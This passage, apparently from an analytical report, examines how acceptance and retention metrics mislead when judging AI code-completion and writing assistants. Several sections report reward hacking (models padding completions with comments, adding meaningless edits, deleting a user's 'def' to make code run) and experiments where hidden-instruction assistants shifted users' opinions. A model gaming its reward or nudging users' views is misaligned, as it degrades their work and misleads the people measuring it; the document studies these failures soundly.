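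Generated and copied files can distort the comparison too. The share of human lines that changed was 46.5% with these files and 25.0% without them. Nearly all the excluded lines came from human pull requests, and most were in one bundled file. Including them could easily make agent code look far more durable than human code.

Gurov measured the effect of tracking over a longer period, using 32.5 million new lines in 120 TypeScript projects. Gurov compared each deleted line with added lines to see whether developers had moved or rewritten it. Developers had moved about 1.8 million deleted lines to a different file and rewritten another 6.5 million. Counting these lines as dead would add three false deaths for every four real ones and reduce the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3.

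The 3.0 years may be somewhat too long, because Gurov's method misses about one in four real deaths. Like the fourth rule in the example, the method also follows a line through every rewrite until someone deletes the last version. The figure is therefore a better estimate of how long code stays in a project, but it doesn't measure how often the first version was right, because a line corrected after a week could still count as having lasted for years.

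### Small edits and large removals

Developers can revise a line where it stands or delete it along with a whole file. If a study treats both as the same event, the larger group can hide patterns in the smaller one. Gurov therefore treated them as competing risks, meaning that a line's survival ends with whichever happens first, and modelled each separately. If a developer deletes a file on day 30, the model for small edits treats its lines as censored on that day.

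Gurov classed a revision as local if the commit deleted or rewrote at most 20 lines of the file, leaving out rewrites that only changed the formatting. The models correctly ranked 56% of comparable pairs of lines within a project when any change counted as the event, and 71% when only local revisions counted. Lowering the limit to five lines raised the figure to 76%.

Small, local edits may be better evidence of intent than large removals, which delete good lines along with bad ones. Of the lines that were added in one commit and later removed, about two thirds were removed together in a single commit. A small edit is more likely to involve a decision about a particular line.

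Gurov did not test whether local revisions show what developers originally wanted, and the better predictions don't establish that they do. Of the 40 lines that the model rated most likely to be revised, 37 were leftover debugging output, overlong lines, long import or export lists, or version numbers. Edits to such lines are easy to predict but don't usually mean that the code was wrong.

Gurov set aside such obvious cases and examined another 40 high-risk lines. Developers had revised 22 of them within a year, mostly with small follow-ups such as renaming a label together with its key. The models' predictions also depended mainly on where and how a line was added, particularly on how few other lines the same commit had added to the file. The models may therefore have identified places where work was continuing rather than code that had disappointed someone. Researchers could test this by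 showing developers a sample of their own local revisions and asking whether each original line was what they wanted at the time.

### What to look for in a survival study

Gurov also reviewed 22 published studies of how long code and related items last, with an AI assistant classifying their methods. Twenty of them treated every way of ending as the same event, seven didn't explain how they followed items through renames and moves, and none clustered their errors. Readers should therefore look for these details before relying on a survival figure:

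- How the study follows renamed files and moved lines, whether it checked this by hand, and whether it removed generated and copied files.
- Whether every line, block or pull request counts equally, and how much of the code comes from the largest contribution.
- Whether it compares agent code with human code from the same projects and the same period.
- Whether the errors are clustered by project, how many projects contain both kinds of code, and how small a difference the study could detect.
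- How long it followed the code, and which contributions this left out. Requiring eight months of data removed 61.7% of Devin's lines and raised its hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. The ratio was almost the same when Rahman and colleagues followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, so the change came from which code they included, not from the extra time.
- Whether it separates small edits from large removals and formatting changes, and how it checked any labels for the purpose of an edit.
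- Who made the later changes, and whether that person had asked for the original code.

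## Experiments with writing assistants

A project's history rarely shows what the developer asked for, or whether the person who changed a line was the same person who had wanted it. Experiments with writing assistants mostly avoid these problems, because the researchers set the task and the same person accepts and edits the text. Researchers can also redesign the assistant and see how acceptance and retention change. But people writing prose may not know what they want to say until they have tried to write it.

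### Why prose is harder to judge than code

A software test can show whether an age check admits eighteen-year-olds, and some parts of an email are just as easy to check. If a recruiter is confirming an interview for Monday at 11:30, a suggestion of "Tuesday" is wrong. But thanks, small talk or the appointment itself would all be acceptable ways to open the email.

Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, argue that a creative task has no clear definition of an acceptable result and that writers work out their goals partly by rewriting. They note that Ernest Hemingway rewrote the ending of *A Farewell to Arms* 39 times. A writer may therefore accept a paragraph from an assistant and later delete it even if the assistant correctly understood the request.

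Retention can also overstate how well a suggestion matches what a writer wants. When many wordings would work, a writer may keep a suggestion because it is good enough, even though they would have preferred several others they never saw.

### Showing more suggestions at once

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) asked 156 people to write four short emails each, such as birthday wishes to a manager or a request for a job reference. Each person wrote one email without suggestions, one with a single suggested phrase at a time, one with lists of three and one with lists of six. The phrases were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had trained further on business emails.

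The third column below is calculated from how often people chose the suggestion in each position on the list.

| Suggestions in the list | Acceptance rate per list | Chance of choosing any one suggestion | Accepted suggestions later modified | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 196 seconds |
| One | 10% | 10% | 26% | 188 seconds |
| Three | 15% | 5.6% | 20% | 209 seconds |
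| Six | 19% | 3.0% | 18% | 247 seconds |

The acceptance rate nearly doubled with the same model because Buschek and colleagues counted a list of suggestions as accepted if the writer kept any phrase from it. If they had counted each phrase separately, the rate would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

The longer lists helped people find phrases that suited them, since they modified fewer of the ones they accepted. But the lists took time to read. The design with six suggestions had the highest acceptance rate but was also the slowest, with emails taking 26% longer to write than with no suggestions. Some people may have been happy with that, as 22% of participants mentioned inspiration when asked what they liked.

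The suggestions also changed people's wording. In the birthday email, people who wrote without suggestions used phrases such as "have a lovely day" 14 times as often as people who had them. Phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common among people with suggestions. Neither wording is a mistake, so people had little reason to edit the suggested one, even if they would have written something warmer themselves.

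### Asking for a suggestion

People accept more suggestions when they have asked for them, as Google's developers did with code edits. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing*, Alves Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek (2023) compared unrequested and requested suggestions with 16 students, who wrote a complaint about old computers and a request for money for a new university building. Eight used Google's Smart Compose, which offers a few words as people type in Google Docs. The other eight pressed a button to get longer passages from OpenAI's GPT-3.

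| Task | Accepted when unrequested | Accepted when requested |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about computers | 35% | 54% |
| Request for funding | 41% | 63% |

The comparison is weak because the groups were tiny and differed in the model and the length of the suggestions. Smart Compose is designed to show a completion only when the model is confident enough, so its acceptance rate also depends on this filter. Alves Pereira and colleagues counted a suggestion as accepted even if the student later deleted it.

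*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) provides a better comparison, because the same people used one model in two ways. Participants acted as a legislator's staff and replied to letters from the public. One group of 40 could request a choice of five sentences at any point. They accepted a suggestion 60.5% of the time when they first highlighted a sentence in the letter that they wanted to answer, and 36.7% of the time when they just asked the assistant to continue their reply.

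Highlighting showed the model what the writer wanted to talk about. Without it, the model received only the last 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of the reply and nothing from the letter. The lower acceptance rate without highlighting may therefore reflect missing information more than the model's writing ability.

Another 40 participants could press a button that put a complete draft into the editor. About 76% of the text in their final replies came from the assistant, compared with 51% for people who requested sentences. The participants with complete drafts left 31 of 120 replies exactly as the assistant had written them and threw the draft away only twice.

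Part of this gap arises because a full draft stays in the editor unless the writer deletes it, whereas a suggested sentence appears only if the writer selects it. People given drafts also finished three replies in about half the time (8.5 minutes, compared with 15.8), and everyone was paid the same $5. They were more satisfied, and other people rated their replies as more helpful, so the drafts may well have been what they wanted. But they were answering for an imaginary politician, and someone replying under their own name might have changed more.

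### Text that writers were meant to rewrite

Zhou and Sterman designed suggestions that people would have to edit. They asked 27 creative writers to spend at least 50 minutes on a short story, using a text editor that offered two kinds of text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A "fluent continuation" carried on from the writer's last sentence. An "intermediate suggestion" combined four unrelated ideas of up to 15 words each: a plot turn, a detail of the setting, a background event and a whimsical line. For a scene from *Alice in Wonderland*, for example, the ideas included a creature with a magical book and a squirrel that sat on Alice's lap.

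| | Fluent continuation | Intermediate suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept in the final story | 60% | 16% |
| Similarity in meaning to the final version (1 = very similar) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Average insertions and deletions per suggestion | 444 | 795 |

Much of the difference in retention comes from the design. A writer who liked one of the four ideas and kept it word for word would retain only about 25% of the suggestion. Writers also used ideas without keeping any of the words, so a suggestion with zero retention can still give the writer the idea for a scene. Some writers saved a fragment for later in the story.

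Edit counts can also be misleading. One writer received a paragraph about a nervous man arriving at a diner for a blind date, kept most of it, and inserted a long passage in the middle about a pager, a secret mission and a lifelong enemy. Every insertion counts as an edit to the suggestion, although the writer was adding to the story rather than correcting the assistant.

Zhou and Sterman wanted to encourage this kind of rewriting because they think it gives writers more control. Training a model to maximize retention would discourage such rewriting.

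### Keeping text without feeling that it is one's own

Writers can also keep text that doesn't feel like theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) asked 176 people to write an email without AI, a project proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, suggested one sentence at a time and only on request. After each task, participants rated their sense of ownership, including how responsible for the text and connected to it they felt.

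About 31% of the proposal and 28% of the cover letter came from the assistant. Participants felt that these tasks took less effort than the email, but their sense of ownership on a seven-point scale was lower by 1.03 points for the proposal and 0.85 points for the cover letter. Because everyone wrote the email without AI, some of the difference may come from the type of document. But a cover letter is about the writer, so it would be surprising if people naturally felt less attached to it than to a business email.

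Participants also made fewer edits with AI, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as less revision. However, their count includes insertions made while typing. Accepting a suggested sentence replaces dozens of keystrokes, so the count would probably fall even if people revised just as much.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to provide a writing sample, whose style the assistant then imitated. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points and the share of AI text by about five percentage points. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks. The better match in style probably made suggestions easier to accept, but only this group had to provide a sample, and contributing their own writing may also have made them feel more like authors.

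More AI text was associated with a weaker sense of ownership in one comparison and a stronger one in the other, so the amount of AI text people keep doesn't show how much they consider it theirs. In the email experiment by Buschek and colleagues, people who accepted more suggestions tended to feel less like the author. That isn't always a problem, since someone answering a routine letter may only want a correct reply and not care whose words it uses.

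### Suggestions that change opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether suggestions can change the writer's aim, which has so far been taken as given, even for writers still working it out. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad. Other people judged the opinion in each sentence, and the writers later answered a survey about their own views.

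Writers with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Jakesch and colleagues measured these effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. It was about 0.5 for opinions in the posts, and 0.22 and 0.19 for opinions in the survey. In the survey, 45% of people who used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

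Careless acceptance explains some of the effect on the posts but probably not all of it. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Most were unaware of the assistant's bias. Even when it contradicted their view, more than half agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

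The survey results are good evidence that the assistant changed opinions on average, because participants were randomly assigned a version. They can't show which individuals changed their minds, because Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand. People who have stated a view may feel committed to it. The survey also asked about attitudes soon after the writing task, so the results don't show whether the shift lasted.

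An ordinary assistant may have a smaller effect than the one in this experiment, which the researchers designed to push a view. In early tests, the model began to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's last sentence to prevent this. A typical assistant would be more likely to follow the writer's lead.

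In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found the same direction of change in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty and standardized testing. A Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, gives the shift as roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people did not accept the text. If so, someone can reject every suggestion and still change their opinion, and an acceptance log would not record the influence. Both studies involved researchers at Cornell University, so a replication by an unconnected group would add more than another large sample.

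### Accepting what isn't wrong

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how this influence works. They gave 19 people the same social media task and a similarly biased assistant, then interviewed each person while they watched a replay of their own writing session.

Many participants had started to think of their own points when a suggestion appeared, then switched to deciding whether they agreed with it. They didn't need to agree strongly to accept it. One accepted sentences because "they just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Some came to trust the assistant after a few good sentences and began pressing Tab without reading to the end.

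When people edited the text they had accepted, they often kept its main idea. Some changes were stylistic, such as replacing "however" with "but". One participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. Both edits change fewer than ten characters, but only the second concerns the writer's beliefs. Measures based on edit distance can't distinguish them, just as they can't distinguish renaming a variable from correcting an age check in code.

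Participants felt in control throughout because they could always reject or change a suggestion. But they could choose only among the ideas the assistant showed them. A suggestion could set the topic even when a participant disagreed with it, as when one person wrote a counterargument to a point they would not otherwise have raised.

Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, presumably because they spent much of the saved time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the post would mention it by 3.97. For example, if 20% of people would have mentioned bullying anyway, about 50% would after seeing a suggestion about it. Counting only the text people wrote themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would take 20%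 to about 29%.

These ratios probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had typed. Someone already writing about bullying was more likely to see suggestions about bullying. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about staying connected. This result supports the accounts in the interviews, but it doesn't replicate the 2023 result, because it comes from the same posts.

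### When an assistant assumes the wrong culture

An assistant can push people in one direction without anyone intending it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. Some of them received suggestions from GPT-4o. Nobody had instructed the model to favour American culture, but its most common suggestions about food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

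The Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they had AI suggestions. They chose more Western subjects and sometimes described their own food and festivals as an outsider would. Yet they accepted more suggestions than the Americans did.

| Average per task | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text from AI | 53% | 42% |
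| Tasks with at least one modified suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

The differences in acceptance and retained AI text are small by the study's own measure (Cliff's delta of 0.29 and 0.27, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every Indian score is higher). The study also treated about 260 pieces of writing as independent in its tests, although only 65 people wrote them, so the results are less certain than they appear. Even so, a company that looked only at acceptance and retained text would probably conclude that the assistant suited Indian users better.

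Agarwal and colleagues take the Indian participants' higher modification rate as a sign that the assistant suited them worse, and report a large effect (*d* = 0.91), but that figure is wrong. They repeatedly drew random samples from the tasks, calculated the modification rate for each sample, and compared the two sets of rates as if they were two groups of people. The samples' rates vary much less than individual people's rates do, which inflates the effect size. The real difference is about four percentage points, with a standard error of about six, so it could easily be due to chance. The Indian participants also accepted more suggestions and therefore had more opportunities to modify one.

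The claim that Americans gained more from each suggestion is doubtful too. Agarwal and colleagues divided writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people write equally fast and one accepts two suggestions while the other accepts four, the first scores twice as high, even if the suggestions helped neither of them. The suggestions reduced total writing time by about the same amount in both groups, 35% in India and 30% in the United States.

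The evidence that the assistant served Indian writers less well therefore comes from what they wrote, not from how they edited it. The record of a session would be the same whether an Indian writer kept a sentence about pizza because they like pizza, because it was easier than explaining a local dish, or because they forgot the dish once pizza was on the screen.

### Satisfying an intention or shaping one

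Suppose four people accept the same sentence about social media and loneliness, and none of them changes it.

| View before writing | Why they keep the sentence | Would they still want it after hearing the other side? |
|---|---|---|
| Social media is harmful | It expresses what they already thought | Yes |
| Undecided | It gives them a good argument they hadn't considered | Yes |
| Undecided | It is the only argument in front of them | No |
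| Social media is mostly good | It is well written and not false | No |

All four have a retention rate of 100%. Retention compares the assistant's text with what the writer wants at the end, so it doesn't distinguish between satisfying the writer's original intention and changing it. Measuring retention later doesn't help if the writer's new opinion lasts.

A reasonable reply to this worry is that people also learn from good suggestions, so a change of mind is often a benefit. An assistant that never affected what people wanted to say could only save them typing. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. If those subjects matter to them, the suggestion helped them write a better post, as a good editor might have done.

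Jakesch and colleagues accept that some participants may have learned something, but doubt that this explains the whole effect. Participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas new arguments would probably have persuaded people gradually. Most participants also didn't notice any influence. Neither point is decisive, because a single good argument can change someone's mind at once and people often forget where they got an idea.

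The experiment's random assignment is a better guide. The two assisted groups began with similar opinions on average, and the assistants moved them in opposite directions. Both groups may have learned true things, since social media does connect families and spread bullying. But if people were only learning, their final opinions should not depend so much on which half of the evidence they saw. Presumably at least some of them would have revised their views after seeing the other half.

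To test this directly, researchers could ask people for their opinions a week before the task, so that the answers would be less likely to affect what they wrote. After the task, they could reveal the assistant's instructions, show writers the suggestions from the opposite version of the assistant, and let them revise their posts. The sentences writers kept after that would be much better evidence of what they wanted than sentences they kept because nobody had offered an alternative.

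## Training completion models on acceptance

Companies can use acceptance to train completion models as well as to judge them. This risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The model may learn to write what users want, but it may also learn to raise acceptance by changing the size or number of its suggestions in ways that don't help anyone.

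### Splitting one suggestion into two

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub predicted that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other would probably turn one acceptance into two without adding many rejections.

Suppose an assistant shows developers 100 two-line suggestions, with 30 characters per line, and they accept 30 of the suggestions. The assistant then starts showing the second line only if the developer accepts the first.

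| | Whole suggestions | Split, same developers accept | Split, 20 more accept the first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 130 | 150 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 46% | 53% |
| Characters accepted | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,400 |

In the middle column, the acceptance rate rises by half, but developers get the same code and have to press Tab twice for it. In the last column, splitting helps twenty developers who would have rejected the whole suggestion because of a bad second line and now get a first line they can use. The acceptance rate hardly distinguishes these two cases, but the number of accepted characters does.

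Splitting suggestions can also raise retention figures. If developers later correct one line in 12 of the 30 whole suggestions they accepted, 60% stay exactly as they were. After the split, the same corrections affect 12 of 60 suggestions, so exact retention rises to 80%.

Ziegler and colleagues still thought acceptance rate was useful for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only criterion, especially when a company changes how the product operates. They also worried about which users would benefit. Copilot's users accepted more suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in other languages, and a company that looks only at the overall rate could ship a model that improves on popular languages and gets worse on rare ones.

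### Ranking the pieces of a correct solution

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a reward based on acceptance would favour fragments. They trained a model on Copilot's logs to predict acceptance using only the surrounding code and the suggestion. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, it ranked the accepted one higher about 70% of the time. An assistant could use such a model to show whichever of several candidate suggestions has the highest predicted acceptance.

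The test used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published with Codex. Each problem has a description and a correct solution, typically seven lines long. The candidates were the correct solution cut off after every token, from the first to the last. For the solution `return np.mean(x)`, for example, one candidate is `return`. None of the candidates contains a mistake, so the test measures only which length the acceptance model ranks highest, ideally the full solution.

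When the prompt included the description and between one and three lines of the solution, the model often ranked a fragment highest. In more than 60 of the 164 problems, the top-ranked candidate was in the shortest fifth, compared with about 33 expected by chance. In at least 40 problems, the top-ranked candidate was the first token alone.

When the prompt contained only the description, this preference disappeared. The preferred stopping points were spread almost evenly between the first token and the end, with no significant difference from an even spread (p = 0.53). This result goes against the prediction that acceptance always favours short suggestions. It still counts against using acceptance as a reward, because the model was no more likely to pick a nearly complete solution than a fragment.

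The experiment has other limits. The acceptance model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, and if those were mostly short, it may have been unreliable on long ones. Its training data probably included few one-word suggestions as well. Mozannar and colleagues also didn't train a code model on these scores or show the fragments to programmers. Their result is evidence that training on this reward would make a model's suggestions worse, but it doesn't show by how much.

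### Why companies want live reactions

Most academic work avoids the problem by not using acceptance. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) surveys reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. For code completion, researchers mostly base the reward on a known correct answer, for example by measuring how closely the completion matches it. They rarely run the code, because a completion is often a fragment that can't run by itself.

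Training a model on known answers means using code that someone has already finished, and GitHub found that this can teach the wrong behavior. GitHub first tried training a model for next edit suggestions on pull requests. According to GitHub, the model tended not to edit unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. Pull requests leave out the intermediate steps and contain almost no examples of when to suggest nothing. GitHub got better results from recordings of volunteers' editing sessions.

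Another advantage of live reactions is that they come from the person whose intention matters. A developer writing an age check knows whether their website should admit eighteen-year-olds, which no public dataset records, and their response to a suggestion reflects at least some of that knowledge. A large product also collects an enormous number of these responses.

### How Cursor taught its model to stay silent

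Cursor made the most direct use of users' acceptances and rejections in 2025, when it trained its completion model, Tab, on them. (Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor is now called Grok Build.) Tab predicts the developer's next action after every keystroke or cursor movement, and handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who describe the training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, wanted the model itself to stop producing suggestions that users would reject, rather than add a separate filter to hide them.

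Their simplified version of the reward is

- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If a model receives a reward of 0.75 when a suggestion is accepted and −0.25 when it is rejected, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Showing nothing always gives a reward of 0, so the model gets the highest average reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To set a different threshold t, a company can use a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection.

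The 25% is a threshold like P* in Mozannar and colleagues' time-cost model, except that it is the same for every suggestion. P* was 75% for the short line in the earlier example. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model would show that line even at a 50% chance of acceptance, which would waste a second of the developer's time on average.

This reward also favours splitting suggestions. In the table above, the 100 whole suggestions earn 5 points (30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25). The split suggestions in the middle column earn 27.5 (60 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25) for the same code and 70 rejections. Cursor's real reward accounts for suggestion size and jumps to other places in the code, which may remove this incentive, but the post doesn't give the formula.

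### The policy gradient and fresh data

To train the model on this reward, Jackson and colleagues used a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the actions are the different suggestions the model could make, including none. The method relies on this formula:

gradient of expected reward = average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)].

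The gradient on the right shows how to adjust the model's internal numbers to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves the model in that direction, and a negative one moves it the opposite way. The formula is useful because Cursor can calculate everything on the right from its logs, without knowing in advance what the user wanted.

Suppose a model is completing a half-written age check. It suggests `if user.age > 18:` 60% of the time, suggests `if user.age >= 18:` 20% of the time, and otherwise shows nothing. Developers accept the first line 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The average reward is −0.05 for the first line and 0.35 for the second, so the update makes the second line more likely and the first less likely.

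This works only if developers notice the difference before they press Tab. If they accept both lines equally often because the two look alike, the reward doesn't favor the correct one. A correction four minutes later doesn't change the reward, because the reward described in the post depends only on the user's first response.

The average in the formula has to cover suggestions from the model Cursor is currently training. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, but the old log only records reactions to the previous version's. That log contains three times as many reactions to `>` as to `>=`, even if the new model suggests `>=` more often. If the new model starts to suggest a call to the project's shared age function, the old log may contain no reactions to that. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and collect their responses before it can take the next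 step. This took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the product handled roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

Fresh data don't correct every mistake, because users can't react to suggestions that the model no longer makes or that a display filter hides. If the model stops making suggestions in some situation after a run of rejections, developers get few new reactions there, even if a later version could have made a good suggestion.

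### More acceptances, or fewer rejections?

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one it replaced, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, total acceptances rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

If the old model had an acceptance rate of 25%, developers accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 750. With the new model, they would see 790 suggestions, accept 253 and reject 537. Acceptances stay almost the same, while rejections fall by 28%. That may benefit developers, since unwanted suggestions interrupt them, but it comes from showing fewer suggestions. Cursor's post gives no evidence that the model became better at writing what developers wanted. It also doesn't report the length of accepted suggestions or how many of them users kept.

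GitHub's November 2025 model for next edit suggestions also made fewer suggestions, and developers accepted a larger share of them. The rate at which developers hid suggestions fell by 25.6%. GitHub trained the model with a reward from another language model, which graded the quality of each edit, and not directly on acceptances. Different rewards can therefore lead to fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate.

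### GitHub's move to retained characters

In its October 2025 account of a new completion model, GitHub says it had optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It was concerned that this could favor short, simple suggestions, and developers said the result didn't meet their needs. GitHub then began to optimize for other measures as well, including accepted and retained characters.

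With the new model, accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If the number of suggestions stayed the same, which the post doesn't report, the average accepted suggestion left about 7% more characters in the code (1.20 ÷ 1.12 = 1.07). The new model also responded 35% faster, and Google's experience suggests that faster suggestions raise acceptance even when the code is no better.

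In an early reinforcement learning run, the model learned to write longer completions and padded them with comments. GitHub describes this as reward hacking and added penalties for unnecessary commentary. In its post, GitHub describes the training rewards in terms of quality, relevance and helpfulness, and doesn't say that retained characters were the reward in that run. The run is therefore evidence that a completion model can exploit its reward, but not that rewarding retained characters caused the padding.

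*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, gives a clearer cause for a similar failure. The model it describes can propose several edits at once. To get more responses with several useful edits, the developers added a small bonus in some training runs for each response with two or more edits. The models learned to add meaningless edits, including trivial comments, and Microsoft removed the bonus. The median number of edits rose from 1.33 to 1.41 with the bonus, but the acceptance rate predicted by a language model was lower (30.7%, compared with 34.4% without the bonus). These figures are rough because each group had only nine models, and the models differed in other ways.

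Microsoft also had trouble with completions that were too short. When it removed Copilot's separate completion model and relied on the new one alone, accepted suggestions fell by 22% and accepted and retained characters by 19%. The team suspected that developers were accepting a promising start, then rewriting or deleting it because the rest was missing. It added 908 examples of longer completions and a second grader that rejects incomplete ones, such as a function's first line without its body or a test that doesn't check anything. Mozannar and colleagues' acceptance model gave higher scores to similar fragments.

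Acceptance still influences the training, but less directly than in Cursor's method. The reward comes from a language model grader and a set of fixed rules. Over 24 rounds, the team adjusted the grader's instructions to make its judgments better match records of which suggestions users had accepted or dismissed. Unlike Cursor's method, this doesn't require a new release every two hours. But if users accepted a wrong line because it looked right, the grader can end up approving such lines too.

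Microsoft tracks retained characters after 30 seconds and five minutes but warns that no single measure is enough. For example, in one of its experiments, dismissals per user fell by 22% when the editor stopped showing people suggestions they had already ignored, even though the model was the same.

### Can anyone game characters per opportunity?

Codeium, later known as Windsurf, had a measure called characters per opportunity. If Nick was right that nobody can game it, using it would make such precautions unnecessary.

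The claim holds up well against the tricks that inflate acceptance rate. If an assistant suggests only semicolons, it gets credit for only one character per acceptance. To test the splitting trick, suppose that the 100 suggestions in the table came from 1,000 opportunities, and that accepting a first line creates one more. Whole suggestions score 1.80 characters per opportunity (1,800 ÷ 1,000). Splitting them lowers the score to 1.75 if it provides no extra help, and raises it to 2.29 if 20 more developers get a useful first line.

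Counting accepted characters works much worse when the assistant pads its suggestions. Suppose developers accept `if user.age > 18:`, which has 17 characters, 40% of the time. The average is then 6.8 accepted characters per suggestion. If the assistant adds a 40-character comment that repeats what the line does, and acceptance falls to 30%, the average rises to 17.1, although fewer developers want the suggestion and those who accept it have a comment to delete.

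The measure also favours long code over short code that does the same job. In a project with a shared function for checking a user's age, the best suggestion may be a call to that function, about 20 characters long. A 200-character copy of the function's contents would score higher even if developers accepted it only a fifth as often. Counting only retained characters would remove the credit for comments that developers delete, but not for comments they leave alone or for duplicated code that works.

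Nick left later edits out because he wanted one measure for the assistant's quality and another, the percentage of code written by AI, for its value to the developer. But separating the two makes the quality measure easier to game.

Comparing companies on characters per opportunity is no more reliable than comparing them on acceptance rate, because each company decides what counts as an opportunity. Codeium reported 1.27 characters per opportunity, while the Copilot users who answered GitHub's 2022 survey averaged 2.14, according to Ziegler and colleagues' tables. The difference doesn't show that Copilot was better. Codeium counted every action in the editor as an opportunity, while Copilot left out moments when a completion seemed inappropriate, which reduced its denominator and raised its score.

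*Diff Diffusion* (2026), which describes a model for predicting edits, uses a different definition of characters per opportunity, based on the edit distance between the code before and after an acceptance. This makes sense for a tool that also deletes and replaces text. But correcting `>` to `>=` counts as one character, while renaming a variable throughout a file may count as hundreds, so a model could raise its score by suggesting large cosmetic changes.

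Nick also claimed that the measure captures "real value". In GitHub's survey, accepted characters per opportunity correlated slightly less with perceived productivity (0.19) than acceptance rate did (0.24). Nick could reply that he would expect this, since he argued that developers "feel" acceptance rate and get a small burst of pleasure whenever they press Tab. He thought it reasonable to give up a little real value for a much higher acceptance rate. But if users' feelings are a poor guide to value, supporting the claim would require evidence from their work, such as whether they finish sooner or make fewer mistakes.

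None of the posts from Cursor, GitHub or Codeium reports such outcomes or any other direct measure of whether users were better off. Codeium's *The Art of Analytics* warns that the company's "percentage of code written" metric isn't the same as productivity. Acceptance also remains a selling point. In *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up*, the editor company Zed introduces its second completion model by saying that the model's acceptance rate is 30% better.

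### One model for people who want different things

Windsurf's new owner, Cognition, returned to the problem of length in February 2026. *Windsurf Tab v2* argues that an acceptance rate can be too high, because a model can achieve a high rate by making only one obvious suggestion an hour. The company tried to increase how much code each press of Tab produces. It reports 54% more characters per prediction on average, with the same acceptance rate. Like characters per opportunity, this figure doesn't show whether the extra characters were useful or whether developers kept them.

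Training produced another case of reward hacking. When a user had just typed `def`, which begins a function in Python, the model tried to make the file runnable again, presumably by deleting the word. A finished program should run, but a user who is partway through typing a function needs to leave the file temporarily broken.

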